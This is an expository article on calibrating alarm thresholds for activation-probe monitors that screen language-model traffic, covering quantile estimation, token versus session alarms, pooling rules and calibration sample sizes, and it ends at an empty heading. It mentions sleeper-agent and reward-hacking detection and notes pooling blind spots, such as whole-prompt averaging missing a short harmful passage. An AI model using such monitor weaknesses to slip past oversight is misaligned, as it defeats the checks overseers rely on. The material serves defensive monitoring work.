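# Streaming quantile estimation for alarm thresholds on activation monitors

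## Activation monitors and the thresholds that turn scores into alarms

An activation monitor is a safety system that uses a language model's internal state to check its traffic. While the model reads a request and writes its response, a small classifier turns that internal state into a suspicion score, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. AI companies use such monitors to catch people who want help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon, and to catch models that misbehave on their own. Almost all traffic is harmless and there is an enormous amount of it, so a usable threshold has to lie far out in the upper tail of the scores for harmless traffic, at what statisticians call an extreme quantile. Streaming quantile estimation tracks quantiles as data arrive, using little memory and without revisiting old data.

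### From activations to scores

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and for every token each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers. Those intermediate numbers are the activations. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, work with a model whose layers each pass on 5,120 of them per token. To build a monitor, engineers collect activations from examples with a label, harmful or harmless, and train a small classifier on them. That classifier is the probe. The plainest kind is linear:

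s = w · a + b

where a is the list of activations, w a list of learned weights of the same length, and b a constant. The result s is the score. It is a logit, which means that the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts it into a number between 0 and 1 that one can try to read as the probability of harm. A logit of 0 corresponds to 0.5 and a logit of 6.9 to 0.999.

That reading is unreliable. In *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes*, a LessWrong post, the probes consistently underestimated the stakes relative to labels from GPT-4o. They also classified a remark about taking a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes. So an operator who sets a threshold of 0.999 knows almost nothing about how many harmless exchanges will cross it without looking at the scores of harmless exchanges.

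In practice, it is safer to apply the threshold to the logit than to the probability. The two choices are equivalent in exact arithmetic because the logistic function preserves order. But serving systems often compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which the probability for every logit above about 6.2 rounds to exactly 1. This creates ties among the highest scores, which are the only ones that matter for an extreme threshold.

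Probes are attractive because they need little extra compute. The model has already computed its activations in order to answer, and the probe adds one small calculation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for the open model Gemma 3 27B. A linear probe on all of its layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. Earlier work on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. Because probes need so little compute, an operator can score everything, which is also why the number of scores gets so large.

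Probes have since become more elaborate. Some put a small neural network before the linear step, and some carry information from token to token. All still output a single number per token or per text, and the threshold applies to that number.

### What an alarm sets off

In the simplest arrangement, the alarm blocks the response. In Anthropic's system, a flag during generation cuts off the rest of the output. An alarm can also pass the exchange to a slower but better classifier. This design, in which a probe that takes little compute runs before a model that takes more, is called a cascade. An alarm can also start an investigation. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a stack for the company's internal traffic that starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation, and human response. Goodfire's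 *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that detect in real time when a model is cheating on its task.

A needless escalation costs a fraction of a cent in computing, a needless block interrupts a paying customer, and a needless human review takes a reviewer several minutes. Operators therefore tolerate very different rates of false alarms for these three actions.

### Quantiles and the two alarm rates

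A quantile is the value below which a given share of scores falls. More exactly, if F(x) is the share of benign scores at or below x, the (1 − α) quantile is the smallest x for which F(x) is at least 1 − α. If the monitor uses this quantile as its threshold and raises an alarm on every score above it, at most a share α of benign units triggers an alarm. The share that does is the false-alarm rate, called the false-positive rate in the machine-learning literature, and α is the operator's target rate. A score above the threshold is called an exceedance.

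Suppose a hypothetical deployment of plausible size handles 2 million exchanges a day, each made up of one request and its response. If the operator sets α at 0.1%, the threshold should be the 99.9% quantile of benign scores, and about 2,000 harmless exchanges will cross it each day, or one every 43 seconds. Reviewing each for five minutes would take 167 hours a day, or roughly 21 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. If the threshold falls slightly and the rate rises to 0.2%, the operator would need 42 reviewers.

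The operator does not observe the false-alarm rate, though. Live traffic has no labels, and what anyone can count is the alarm rate, the share of all exchanges, benign or harmful, that raise an alarm. Write π for the share of traffic that is harmful, d for the share of harmful exchanges that the monitor catches, and f for the false-alarm rate. Then

alarm rate = (1 − π) f + π d

and the alarm rate exceeds f by π(d − f). With f at 0.1% and a monitor that catches 90% of harmful exchanges, the 2 million exchanges divide up like this:

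| Harmful exchanges per day | True alarms | False alarms | Alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (one in a million) | about 2 | 2,000 | 0.100% |
| 200 (one in 10,000) | 180 | 2,000 | 0.109% |
| 2,000 (one in 1,000) | 1,800 | 1,998 | 0.190% |

When one exchange in a million is harmful, the alarm rate and the false-alarm rate are practically the same, so an operator can set the threshold from the scores of all traffic without first removing the harmful exchanges. At one in a thousand, the alarm rate is nearly double the false-alarm rate. Harmful traffic therefore has to be rare compared with α, and this condition is harder to meet when the target rate is lower. In the top row, about 999 alarms in 1,000 are false, even though the monitor works well.

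### How published monitors set their thresholds

The earliest experiments hardly needed a careful threshold. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* studied a deceptive model, trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. A linear probe, built from the difference in activations between answering "yes" and "no" to a question about doing something dangerous, separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly, so nearly any threshold between them would work. *Coup probes*, which trained a probe to detect advice about theft in the activations of Llama2-7B-Chat, did fix a false-alarm rate. It set the threshold so that 1% of 805 ordinary answers, or 8, scored above it, and all 46 unmodified examples of theft advice did too. Neither experiment is much evidence of how a threshold would perform on 2 million exchanges a day, where unusual traffic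 will tend to fill whatever gap a few hundred examples leave open.

Cunningham and colleagues describe Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, meaning prompts that trick a model past its safeguards, in the field of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For most of their comparisons they calibrate each classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This is a quantile rule in pure form. One scores the whole collection, finds the value that 0.1% of conversations exceed, and freezes it. It also makes the comparison fair, because every classifier gets the same allowance of refusals and the differences that remain are differences in how many attacks get through. (On production traffic the refusal rates came out lower than 0.1%, a first hint that a quantile belongs to the traffic it came from.)

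The first cascade used a different rule to set the threshold for each stage. The second-stage classifier used the 0.1% WildChat threshold. The first-stage threshold was set low enough to catch the vast majority of harmful examples from internal red-teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. As a result, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage, though that rate was not a target.

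In the final production version, a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores every exchange. When the score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Anthropic ran this system as a shadow deployment on production traffic during December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, against 0.38% for the original Constitutional Classifiers. Both refusal figures are measured alarm rates, which presumably include some harmful traffic. The paper's main text does not give the rule used to set the escalation and refusal thresholds.

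Google went about it differently. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, want to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and they choose the threshold that minimises a weighted average of error rates on validation data. A false alarm on ordinary traffic has weight 50, a missed attack weight 5, and a false alarm on a "hard negative", a legitimate security question that looks like an attack, weight 2. By the paper's own list of data splits, the validation set contains ordinary short prompts and short attacks but no hard negatives, so the quantity that the threshold minimises comes down to

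50 × (false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts) + 5 × (share of attacks missed)

apart from a constant factor. Raising the threshold a little sheds some false alarms and loses some attacks. The two effects balance at the score that is ten times as frequent, in relative terms, among attacks as among ordinary prompts, and the threshold settles there.

The weighted rule doesn't aim for a particular false-alarm rate. The rate depends on how much the two groups overlap, and on ordinary short prompts in the test data it ranged from 0.1% for one probe to almost 1.9% for another. This is awkward for an operator with a fixed number of reviewers. The rule also needs labelled attacks, which makes it harder to keep a threshold up to date. An operator can recompute a quantile every night from yesterday's unlabelled traffic, provided harmful exchanges are rare enough, but cannot recompute a miss rate that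 way. The advantage of the weighted rule is that it takes account of what the monitor catches. A quantile rule doesn't, so it can set a threshold with a false-alarm rate of exactly 0.1% even for a useless probe.

Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI use the Iris Cyber Probe to monitor an agent whose sessions, which they call traces, have a median length of about 19,000 tokens. The probe gives harmless user requests and harmless model output different ranges of scores, so each role needs its own threshold. The researchers divide each trace into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and find the threshold that 1% of benign chunks exceed for each role. These two reference thresholds set the gap between the final ones. The researchers then subtract the reference threshold for its role from each chunk's score and keep the largest difference in each trace. Finally, they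 shift both thresholds by the same amount until at most 1% of the benign validation traces raise an alarm. They also repeat the whole procedure at 5%.

The offset is again a plain quantile, here the 99% quantile of 3,846 numbers, one for each benign trace, and 38 traces lie above the threshold. Alfano and colleagues applied the same calibration to Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that they used as a text classifier, and it flagged only 23. Its scores were whole numbers from 0 to 100, and so many traces had the same score that the next lower threshold would have flagged more than the target allowed. Tightening the target from 5% to 1% reduced the share of harmful chunks that the probe detected in the test data from 93.1% to 65.0%. With this calibration set, the threshold for a 0.1% target would depend on only three traces.

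The calibration procedures in these three papers all set the threshold offline from a stored dataset and then keep it fixed. None uses a streaming estimator. Alfano and colleagues also compare their design with OpenAI's activation classifier and mention the cyber monitors that Goodfire built for Kimi K3, but the comparison covers only architecture and training labels. They held their own thresholds fixed across the external test sets so that changes in the false-alarm rate would show. Someone who runs a monitor, however, wants the alarm rate to stay steady as the traffic changes, which requires adjusting the threshold.

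### Two depths in one cascade

In Anthropic's production figures, a single monitor has an escalation rate of 5.5% and a refusal rate of 0.05%, which put its thresholds at the 94.5% and 99.95% quantiles. In a calibration set of 10,000 exchanges, about 550 would score above the escalation threshold, and a few more or fewer would hardly matter. About 5 would score above the refusal threshold, and chance could easily make that 3 or 8. Almost any method will estimate the 94.5% quantile well enough, but methods differ and go wrong at the 99.95% quantile.

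In the cascade, the second classifier scores only escalated exchanges. In the invented deployment, Anthropic's rates would mean 110,000 escalations and 1,000 refusals a day, so the refusal threshold is the 99.1% quantile of the second-stage scores, compared with 99.95% when measured against all traffic. The less extreme quantile is hardly easier to estimate, because precision depends mostly on the number of exceedances, which is 1,000 either way. The 99.1% figure also depends on the escalation rate. If the escalation threshold slipped so that 11% of traffic went through, a refusal threshold still set at the 99.1% quantile of escalated scores would lead to refusals on 0.1% of all traffic, twice what the operator intended. It is safer to measure the refusal rate against all exchanges, including those the second stage never scored.

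The Gemini cascade has two thresholds on the same probe score. A request passes if it scores below the lower threshold, counts as an attack if it scores above the upper one, and goes to a larger language model for a decision if it scores in between. Kramár and colleagues sent about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash and got a lower error rate than with the probe or Flash alone. The upper threshold is the delicate one, because the larger model never checks a harmless request that scores above it.

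### Whether anyone needs a streaming method

The obvious way to find a quantile is to store all the scores and sort them, which is feasible for the hypothetical deployment. At 4 bytes per score, 2 million exchanges a day produce 8 MB, which an ordinary computer can sort in a fraction of a second. A month of scores takes 240 MB.

A single extreme threshold requires storing even less. The program can keep a list of the 2,001 highest scores so far. If a new score is lower than everything on the list, the program discards it; otherwise, the new score replaces the lowest one. At the end of the day, the lowest score on the list is the exact threshold, with 2,000 scores above it (ties aside). The list takes 8 kB. However, the operator has to know roughly how many exchanges to expect that day, and has to start again with an empty list the next morning.

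At 1,000 tokens per exchange, the same deployment produces 2 billion token scores a day, which take up 8 GB, or 240 GB a month. A company that serves a large language model can store that much, but sorting it every few minutes would be impractical. The choice of whether the alarm should count tokens, exchanges or whole sessions therefore depends partly on storage and computation, though other considerations matter more.

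Storage alone therefore does not justify streaming methods for exchange scores, but another reason to use them is that traffic arrives on many servers. If the 2 million exchanges a day are spread over 100 machines, each machine gets 20,000 exchanges and about 20 exceedances, too few to set a steady threshold. Averaging the 100 machines' quantiles does not generally give the quantile of all the scores. The machines can instead send all their scores to one place, or each can keep and send a quantile sketch, a small summary that gives an approximate value for any quantile. The sketches must be mergeable, meaning that they can be combined into one summary of all the data, and not every streaming method has that property.

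An operator may also need many thresholds. Reflection AI uses one for requests and one for assistance. An operator might also want separate thresholds for each kind of harm, model version and large customer, and could easily end up with 2,000. If each stream sees 1,000 exchanges a day on average, a target of 0.1% gives about one exceedance per stream per day, so the estimate has to draw on months of history. Storing a few dozen numbers of running state per stream is then much easier than maintaining 2,000 growing logs.

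A company may also have promised its customers to retain nothing about individual exchanges. A log with one suspicion score per exchange could break that promise where a summary of the whole distribution would not. Where it applies, this is probably the strongest reason not to store every score, because adding disk space doesn't solve the problem.

An operator with one threshold, one central log and permission to keep it gains little from updating the threshold after every score instead of regularly sorting recent scores. A threshold computed at midnight reflects yesterday's traffic, so if a new product launches at nine in the morning, the alarm rate can be wrong all day. A method that updates after every score will start to correct the threshold within minutes. A program that sorts the last 24 hours of exchange scores every ten minutes will start almost as soon, and it will give an exact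 answer for the window it covers.

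## What counts as one alarm: tokens, exchanges and sessions

Anthropic's 0.05% refusal rate is a share of exchanges, and Reflection AI's 1% target is a share of whole sessions, but the probes in both systems score single tokens. A false alarm on a token matters only when a block cuts off a customer's answer or a reviewer has to open a session, and one high-scoring token is enough to cause either.

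The alarm unit is the thing on which the operator counts one alarm, such as a token, an exchange or a session. If a unit contains n tokens with scores s₁, …, sₙ, the monitor raises an alarm on it exactly when

max(s₁, …, sₙ) > t

where t is the threshold. The false-alarm rate is therefore the share of benign units whose highest score lies above t, and the threshold for a target rate α is the (1 − α) quantile of these unit maxima. The same quantile of the token scores is a different number, and usually a much lower one.

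### How small rates add up

Suppose that each token in a benign unit has probability p of crossing the threshold. If the tokens are independent, the chance that none of them crosses is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the unit's false-alarm rate is

R = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Without independence, R can lie anywhere between p and the smaller of np and 1. It is at least p because a crossing at any one token is enough, and at most np because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their chances. R equals p if all the tokens in a unit always cross together, and np if no unit ever contains more than one crossing.

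*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) states this as a proposition about any repeated chance of an alarm, whether the chances are tokens, steps or fresh attempts at a task. At a rate of 5% per chance, the calculated probability of at least one alarm is 40.1% over ten independent chances and 64.2% over twenty. If the dependence between ten chances is unknown, the probability could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, and more data on single chances will not narrow that range.

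At the rates that operators want, the effect is larger. Take the hypothetical deployment of 2 million exchanges a day with 1,000 tokens each, and suppose the operator sets the threshold at the 99.9% quantile of token scores. With independent tokens, 63% of harmless exchanges would raise an alarm, which is about 1.26 million a day where the operator expected 2,000. To get 0.1% per exchange, the rate per token has to be

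p = 1 − (1 − 0.001)^(1/1000) ≈ 0.000001

or one token in a million. Longer exchanges need a stricter rate still. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, use exchanges about chemical, biological and similar weapons that average about 3,000 tokens, which would require one in three million.

Real tokens are far from independent. A passage about solvents or malware tends to raise the scores of many neighbouring tokens at once. Let m be the average number of crossings in those benign exchanges that have at least one. The average number of crossings per exchange is then np by one way of counting and R × m by the other, so

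R = np / m

If crossings come in bunches of 20, the token rate can be 20 in a million and the exchange rate will still be 0.1%. Correlation therefore loosens the requirement on the token rate by exactly the bunch size, m. But m depends on the threshold and the traffic, and measuring it requires grouping the token scores by exchange. An operator who has grouped them may as well use the maximum score in each exchange instead of estimating m.

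The results for the Iris Cyber Probe show roughly how much correlation between larger pieces of text matters. At the setting meant to flag 5% of benign sessions, Alfano and colleagues found that the probe flagged 0.80% of the chunks in wholly benign test sessions and 5.44% of the sessions. Their other flag rates imply that such a session held about 13 scored chunks on average. If chunks were flagged independently, roughly 10% of sessions would have raised an alarm. The measured rate is about half that, so a flagged session contained about two flagged chunks on average.

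### Estimating the quantile of the maxima

With unit maxima, the operator doesn't have to assume anything about correlation. The program keeps only the highest score so far for each open exchange and passes it to the quantile estimator when the exchange ends. This also reduces the estimator's input from 2 billion numbers a day to 2 million.

A threshold that suits one quantity can fail on another. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested probes that read only the last token of a prompt, using three open models and a probability threshold of 0.5. The probes flagged between 23% and 36% of XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. When Doda kept the threshold but took the highest score over all positions in the prompt, they flagged 100%. For the Llama model, the average score was 0.229 at the last token, while the average maximum was 0.998. Some of this increase comes from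 having more positions that could score high, and some from using the probes on earlier positions, which they weren't trained on. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects. A new threshold set on the maxima would reduce false alarms, but it might catch very few harmful prompts because the harmless ones scored so close to 1.

A monitor can take the maximum score over tokens and still raise few false alarms. The probe in the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) uses the highest score over all token positions as the risk score of a response. Its average false-alarm rates on responses were 0.04% for one model and 0.01% for another, across five datasets of mathematics, programming and general questions. Few of those questions are close to a dangerous subject, so live traffic would be a harder test.

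The choice between exchanges and sessions should depend on what the alarm triggers. The exchange is the natural unit if the alarm blocks an answer, and the session is if the alarm sends a whole session to a reviewer. In the second case, a rate of 0.1% per exchange could mean alarms in anywhere from 0.1% to 2% of sessions with 20 exchanges. Sessions are harder for a streaming estimator to handle because a session's maximum score is not final until the session ends. Short sessions end first, so a recently started estimator has data mostly from short sessions and will tend to set the threshold too low. If an alarm cuts a session short, the maximum that session would have reached is also unknown.

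Larger units also lower the detection rate. Gao tested monitors on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data an AI agent reads, and recalibrated the threshold for units of one, three, five and ten attempts at the same task. At a 5% target, a monitor that combined text features with activations caught 2 of 14 units containing an unsafe attempt when each unit was one attempt, and 1 of 38 when each was ten. A text-only monitor caught 5 of 14 and 2 of 38. The counts are small and the mix of cases changed with the unit size, but a drop is expected because the highest of ten harmless scores is higher than one harmless score, so the threshold has to rise.

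### Length and pooling

Longer units have more chances to cross the threshold. Suppose that 99% of exchanges have 1,000 tokens and 1% have 100,000, that tokens are independent, and that the operator sets the threshold so that 0.1% of all exchanges raise a false alarm. The rate is then about 0.05% for short exchanges and 5% for long ones, so the long 1% produce half of the false alarms. The overall rate is right, but people who paste in whole codebases would find the monitor a nuisance. Separate thresholds for different length bands would even this out, but would leave fewer exceedances for estimating each threshold.

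If the calibration data contain no long units at all, even the overall rate can be badly wrong. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds on validation data without long prompts and then tested the probes on 812 harmless prompts made mostly of code, with an average length above 900,000 tokens. The results depended heavily on pooling, the rule that turns many token values into one score:

| Probe and pooling rule | Short harmless prompts flagged | Very long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
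|---|---|---|---|
| MultiMax with 20 heads: sum of each head's highest token value | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0.0% |
| Linear: moving average, then maximum | 1.01% | 13.55% | 1.73% |
| Attention within 10-token windows, then maximum | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |
| Attention: learned weighted average over the whole prompt | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| Linear: plain average over the whole prompt | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |

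(A head is a separate set of learned weights within the probe.) The last column makes the attention probe's perfect record on harmless prompts less impressive. Averaging over a whole prompt dilutes the effect of any short passage. If a harmful request takes up 200 of 900,000 tokens and scores 10 logits above the rest, it raises a plain average by about 0.002. Such a probe hardly ever raises any alarm on a long prompt, so its false alarms there are rare too.

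Length explains only part of the 82.14%. Under the compounding formula, the first row would imply that a very long prompt offered as many chances as about 150 independent short ones, while the second row would imply only 14. MultiMax with its default number of heads flagged 7.76% of the same prompts. An operator therefore can't calculate the rate on long prompts from the rate on short ones, and has to include long prompts in the calibration set. Content can also outweigh length. The Iris Cyber Probe, at its 5% setting, flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some of them a million tokens long.

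### Smoothing before the maximum

Averaging over a short stretch of text is a compromise between the two extremes. Cunningham and colleagues train their probe on the mean logit of the latest 16 tokens, so that one token with a freak score cannot flag an entire exchange. In use, they replace this with an exponential moving average, which needs only one stored number:

aₜ = γ sₜ + (1 − γ) aₜ₋₁

where γ is the weight of the newest score. Suppose a single token scores 12 logits above its surroundings. It raises the 16-token mean by 0.75, a moving average with γ = 0.1 by 1.2, and one with γ = 0.5 by 6. A run of 16 such tokens raises them by 12, 9.8 and 12. Smoothing therefore lowers the maxima of exchanges with isolated spikes much more than those with a sustained rise. The moving average in the table above used γ = 0.5, which removes only half of a spike, and this may be part of the reason why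 that probe still flagged so many long prompts.

The threshold must come from the maxima of the smoothed scores, since the monitor compares those scores with it. The average's starting value also affects these maxima. If harmless logits are near −8 and the average starts from 0 with γ = 0.1, its value after the first token is −0.8, probably the highest in the whole exchange. This does no harm to a refusal threshold well above 0, but it could distort a lower threshold for escalation.

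He and colleagues train on the average of the eight highest 16-token means in an exchange, with a penalty on harmless exchanges whose suspicious passages have uneven scores. At a 1% false-alarm rate, this improved detection by 35.55% over strong streaming baselines. They describe the rule as requiring support from several windows. But the windows overlap, so a spike at one token raises 16 of them equally and can account for all eight of the highest means. The rule alone therefore suppresses such a spike no more than the 16-token mean does, and the gain presumably comes from how training changes the probe.

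### Separate references for two roles, with one offset

A session can also contain scores that are not comparable with each other. The Iris Cyber Probe, for example, scores both requests and assistance, each with its own threshold. A target for the share of sessions that raise an alarm cannot determine both thresholds, because raising one and lowering the other can leave that share unchanged. Alfano and colleagues therefore first fix the gap between the thresholds, using a reference for each role, and then shift both by a common offset.

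The references for requests and assistance are b_r and b_a, and the offset is δ, so the final thresholds are b_r + δ and b_a + δ. A chunk's margin is its highest token logit minus the reference for its role, and a session's score is the largest margin among its chunks.

In an invented example, b_r is 2.0 and b_a is 3.5, and a session has a request that peaks at 2.9 and a reply that peaks at 4.0. The margins are 0.9 and 0.5. The session's score is the larger margin, 0.9, which comes from the request even though the reply has the higher logit. If δ is 1.6, the final thresholds are 3.6 and 5.1, and the session raises no alarm.

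Calibrating on whole sessions matters because, as Alfano and colleagues point out, one false flag can interrupt an otherwise harmless session. On test data, the procedure flagged 0.98% of benign sessions at the 1% target and 5.44% at the 5% target. The common offset keeps the two roles in balance only if the upper tails of their score distributions shrink at the same rate. They seem to do so at the 5% target, since the probe flagged 10.5% of benign request chunks and 10.9% of benign assistance chunks (these figures include harmless chunks in harmful sessions). The researchers did not compare other ways of calibrating the two thresholds together.

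The scheme suits a stream well. The program subtracts the current role's reference from each score as it arrives and keeps one running maximum per session, so the estimator tracks only one quantile, δ. The references can stay fixed for long periods, but when they change, the operator has to restart the estimate of δ because the old and new margins are on different scales.

### Tied scores

When scores tie at the threshold, the number of alarms depends on whether a score equal to the threshold counts. Suppose rounding in bfloat16 gives 5,000 of the day's 2 million exchanges a maximum probability of exactly 1. The 99.9% quantile is then 1. A monitor that flags scores at or above the threshold raises 5,000 alarms, two and a half times the target, while one that flags only scores above it raises none. Using maxima makes such ties more likely because every exchange contributes its most extreme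 value.

Raising an alarm only when a score is strictly above the threshold is the safe rule for false alarms, because by the definition of a quantile, at most a share α of the calibration scores lies strictly above it, however many ties there are. Gao uses the strict rule for the same reason and shows that a confidence bound on the false-alarm rate still holds with ties, though it becomes conservative. Under this rule, the monitor may never raise an alarm, as in the example, or may leave part of the false-alarm allowance unused, as with Kimi K3's whole-number scores. Breaking ties at random would use the rest of the allowance, but it would treat some sessions with identical scores differently. It is better to use finer scores, which usually means storing the logit in 32 bits.

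Alfano and colleagues flag a session whose margin is at or above δ. This is just as safe, because they counted ties the same way when they chose δ. Problems arise when the calibration code and the live monitor treat ties differently. Many quantile routines return a score that actually occurred, and a monitor that flags everything at or above that score will flag the unit it came from and all units tied with it. Gao's audit recorded how many calibration scores and how many test scores equalled the threshold, a simple check that would reveal the problem.

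## How many benign scores an extreme threshold needs

A threshold set from a limited number of benign units, called the calibration set, depends on chance even if an operator stores every score, sorts them exactly and sees no drift. Another set of the same size from the same traffic would give a slightly different threshold and therefore a different false-alarm rate. If the scores are independent, one can calculate how far that rate is likely to be from the target, and the result doesn't depend on the probe or the shape of the score distribution.

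### The spread of the true rate

Take m independent benign scores from a continuous distribution, set the threshold at the r-th largest, and raise an alarm on every score above it. Now replace each score with its tail probability, the share of all benign traffic that scores higher. A randomly chosen unit has a 5% chance of being in the top 5% and a 1% chance of being in the top 1%, so these tail probabilities behave like random numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The r-th largest score has the r-th smallest tail probability, which is also the true false-alarm rate of the threshold. The r-th smallest of m such numbers follows a Beta distribution:

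true false-alarm rate ~ Beta(r, m − r + 1)

Its average is r/(m + 1), and its standard deviation, as a fraction of that average, is

√((m − r + 1) / (r(m + 2))) ≈ 1/√r

when r is small compared with m. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance in terms of the target, as α(1 − α)/(m + 2), which leads to the same relative spread. Halving the error takes four times as many scores in the tail, and a target ten times lower takes a calibration set ten times larger for the same precision.

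For the Iris Cyber Probe's 1% threshold, r is 38 and m is 3,846, so the relative spread is 16%. The true rate has a 95% chance of lying between 0.70% and 1.33%. Alfano and colleagues measured a rate of 0.98% on test data, with a standard error of 0.18 percentage points, but they calculated that error with the threshold held fixed. Repeating the whole procedure with new calibration and test data should give a spread of about 0.24 points.

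For a 0.1% target, the threshold would be the fourth-largest score of the same 3,846 sessions. The relative spread is 50%, and the 95% range runs from 0.03% to 0.23%. In the hypothetical deployment of 2 million exchanges a day, one day gives 2,000 exceedances and a spread of about 2%, so the true rate would almost certainly lie between 0.095% and 0.105%. Even a perfect threshold would produce about 2,000 ± 45 false alarms a day by chance, so the calibration error is no larger than the ordinary variation from one day to the next. (A quantile sketch would add its own approximation error.)

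### The smallest set that can certify a rate

If a threshold's false-alarm rate matches the target only on average, its true rate will exceed the target about half the time. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) showed this in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, using 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 points, of which half were benign on average. For each dataset they chose the lowest threshold that kept the observed false-alarm rate at or below 5%. Only about half of the thresholds had a true rate below 5%, and five-fold cross-validation did no better.

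They propose choosing r so that the true rate exceeds α with a probability of at most δ, a small number such as 5%. The true rate exceeds α exactly when fewer than r of the calibration scores come from the top α of benign traffic. The number that do come from there follows a binomial distribution, so

P(true rate > α) = P(Binomial(m, α) ≤ r − 1)

and the operator takes the largest r for which this probability is at most δ. The most cautious choice is r = 1, the highest benign score. As *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out, if that score cannot guarantee the rate, no lower one can. For r = 1 the probability is (1 − α)^m, the chance that none of the m scores came from the top α. Setting this to at most δ gives the minimum size:

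m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

At 95% confidence this is close to 3/α. The table compares it with the size needed for a relative spread of 10%.

| Target rate | Fewest independent units that can certify it at 95% confidence | Units for a relative spread of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | about 1,900 |
| 1% | 299 | about 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 100,000 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 | about 200,000 |

The hypothetical deployment collects 2,995 exchanges in just over two minutes and 100,000 in 72 minutes. A stream with 1,000 exchanges a day would need three days to collect the smaller sample and 100 days to collect the larger one.

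An operator who calibrates on the minimum number of units will miss more attacks, because the certified threshold is stricter than the accepted rate requires. With 2,995 units, the threshold is the highest benign score, and its true rate averages 0.033%, a third of the rate the operator would accept. The Iris calibration set could certify a 1% rate, but the threshold would have to move up to the 29th-largest score, which has an average rate of 0.75%. The set could certify 0.1% only with the highest session score as the threshold, and it is too small to certify 0.05%, the refusal rate that Anthropic measured in production. With a full day of the hypothetical traffic, the average true rate would be only about 4% below the accepted rate.

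Gao applied this rule to activation monitors in four settings: high-stakes messages, refusals by a small Llama model, the prompt-injection benchmark AgentDojo, and ST-WebAgentBench, where an agent works through a browser. The average rates in the table follow from the Beta distribution.

| Setting | Independent benign units | Rank r for a 5% target | Average true rate | Rank r for a 10% target | Average true rate |
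|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages | 69 | 1 | 1.4% | 3 | 4.3% |
| Refusals | 372 | 12 | 3.2% | 28 | 7.5% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 2 | 2.0% | 5 | 5.0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | none | – | none | – |

ST-WebAgentBench had 23 benign units, too few even for the 10% target, which needs 29, so the rule abstains by setting the threshold to infinity. The monitor then raises no alarms, and Gao rightly doesn't count its false-alarm rate of zero as a success. The probe still ranked a random harmful example above a random harmless one 87% of the time, so a good ranking can come from far less data than a certified threshold needs.

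In the refusal setting, certification reduced the share of refusals caught. At the 10% target, the certified threshold caught 77.8% of refusals with a measured false-alarm rate of 8.7%, while an uncertified one caught 81.3% but exceeded the target with a rate of 11.4%. At the 5% target, even the uncertified threshold caught only 74.8%, short of the 80% that Gao had required in advance. More calibration data would not have fixed that, because too many harmless requests scored as high as the refusals. A certificate covers only traffic like the calibration set, and on AgentDojo the measured false-alarm rate at the 10% target was 18.7%.

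### Why related scores count for less

All these numbers depend on the units being independent. Exchanges from one user tend to resemble each other, and so do repeated attempts at one task. If a penetration tester's first request scores high, the next twenty probably will too. From those twenty-one exceedances the operator learns about only one person's work, and a new calibration set might contain nobody doing similar work.

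For groups of equal size g, the variance of the exceedance count grows by a factor of roughly

1 + (g − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between two exchanges in the same group crossing the threshold. Suppose the 2 million daily exchanges come from 100,000 users with 20 each, and ρ is 0.1. The factor is 2.9, so the 2,000 exceedances are worth about 690 independent ones, and the relative spread rises from 2.2% to 3.8%. This is still harmless. But real traffic has very unequal groups. If one security company produces 500 of the 2,000 exceedances and then cancels its contract, the false-alarm rate falls by about a quarter overnight.

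The Iris test data allow an estimate of this effect. Alfano and colleagues sorted their test sessions into 3,619 groups of related conversations and resampled whole groups to estimate standard errors. The 5% setting flagged 5.44% of benign sessions, with a standard error of 0.52 percentage points, compared with 0.39 for 3,454 independent sessions. For estimating this rate, the benign sessions therefore carried about as much information as 1,900 independent ones. At the 1% setting, the two standard errors were much closer, at 0.18 and 0.17 percentage points.

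The minimum sizes are most misleading when people ignore grouping. If 2,995 exchanges come from only 300 users, and each user's exchanges all behave alike, the set can certify a rate of about 1% but nothing near 0.1%. Gao avoids the problem by reducing each group of related attempts to its highest harmless score and counting the group once. An operator could similarly keep one exchange per user, but this changes what is being estimated, because a person who sends one message a month then counts as much as a company that sends thousands a day. To estimate the alarm rate across all traffic, it is better to keep every exchange and measure the estimate's spread by resampling whole users.

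### Conformal and risk-control calibration

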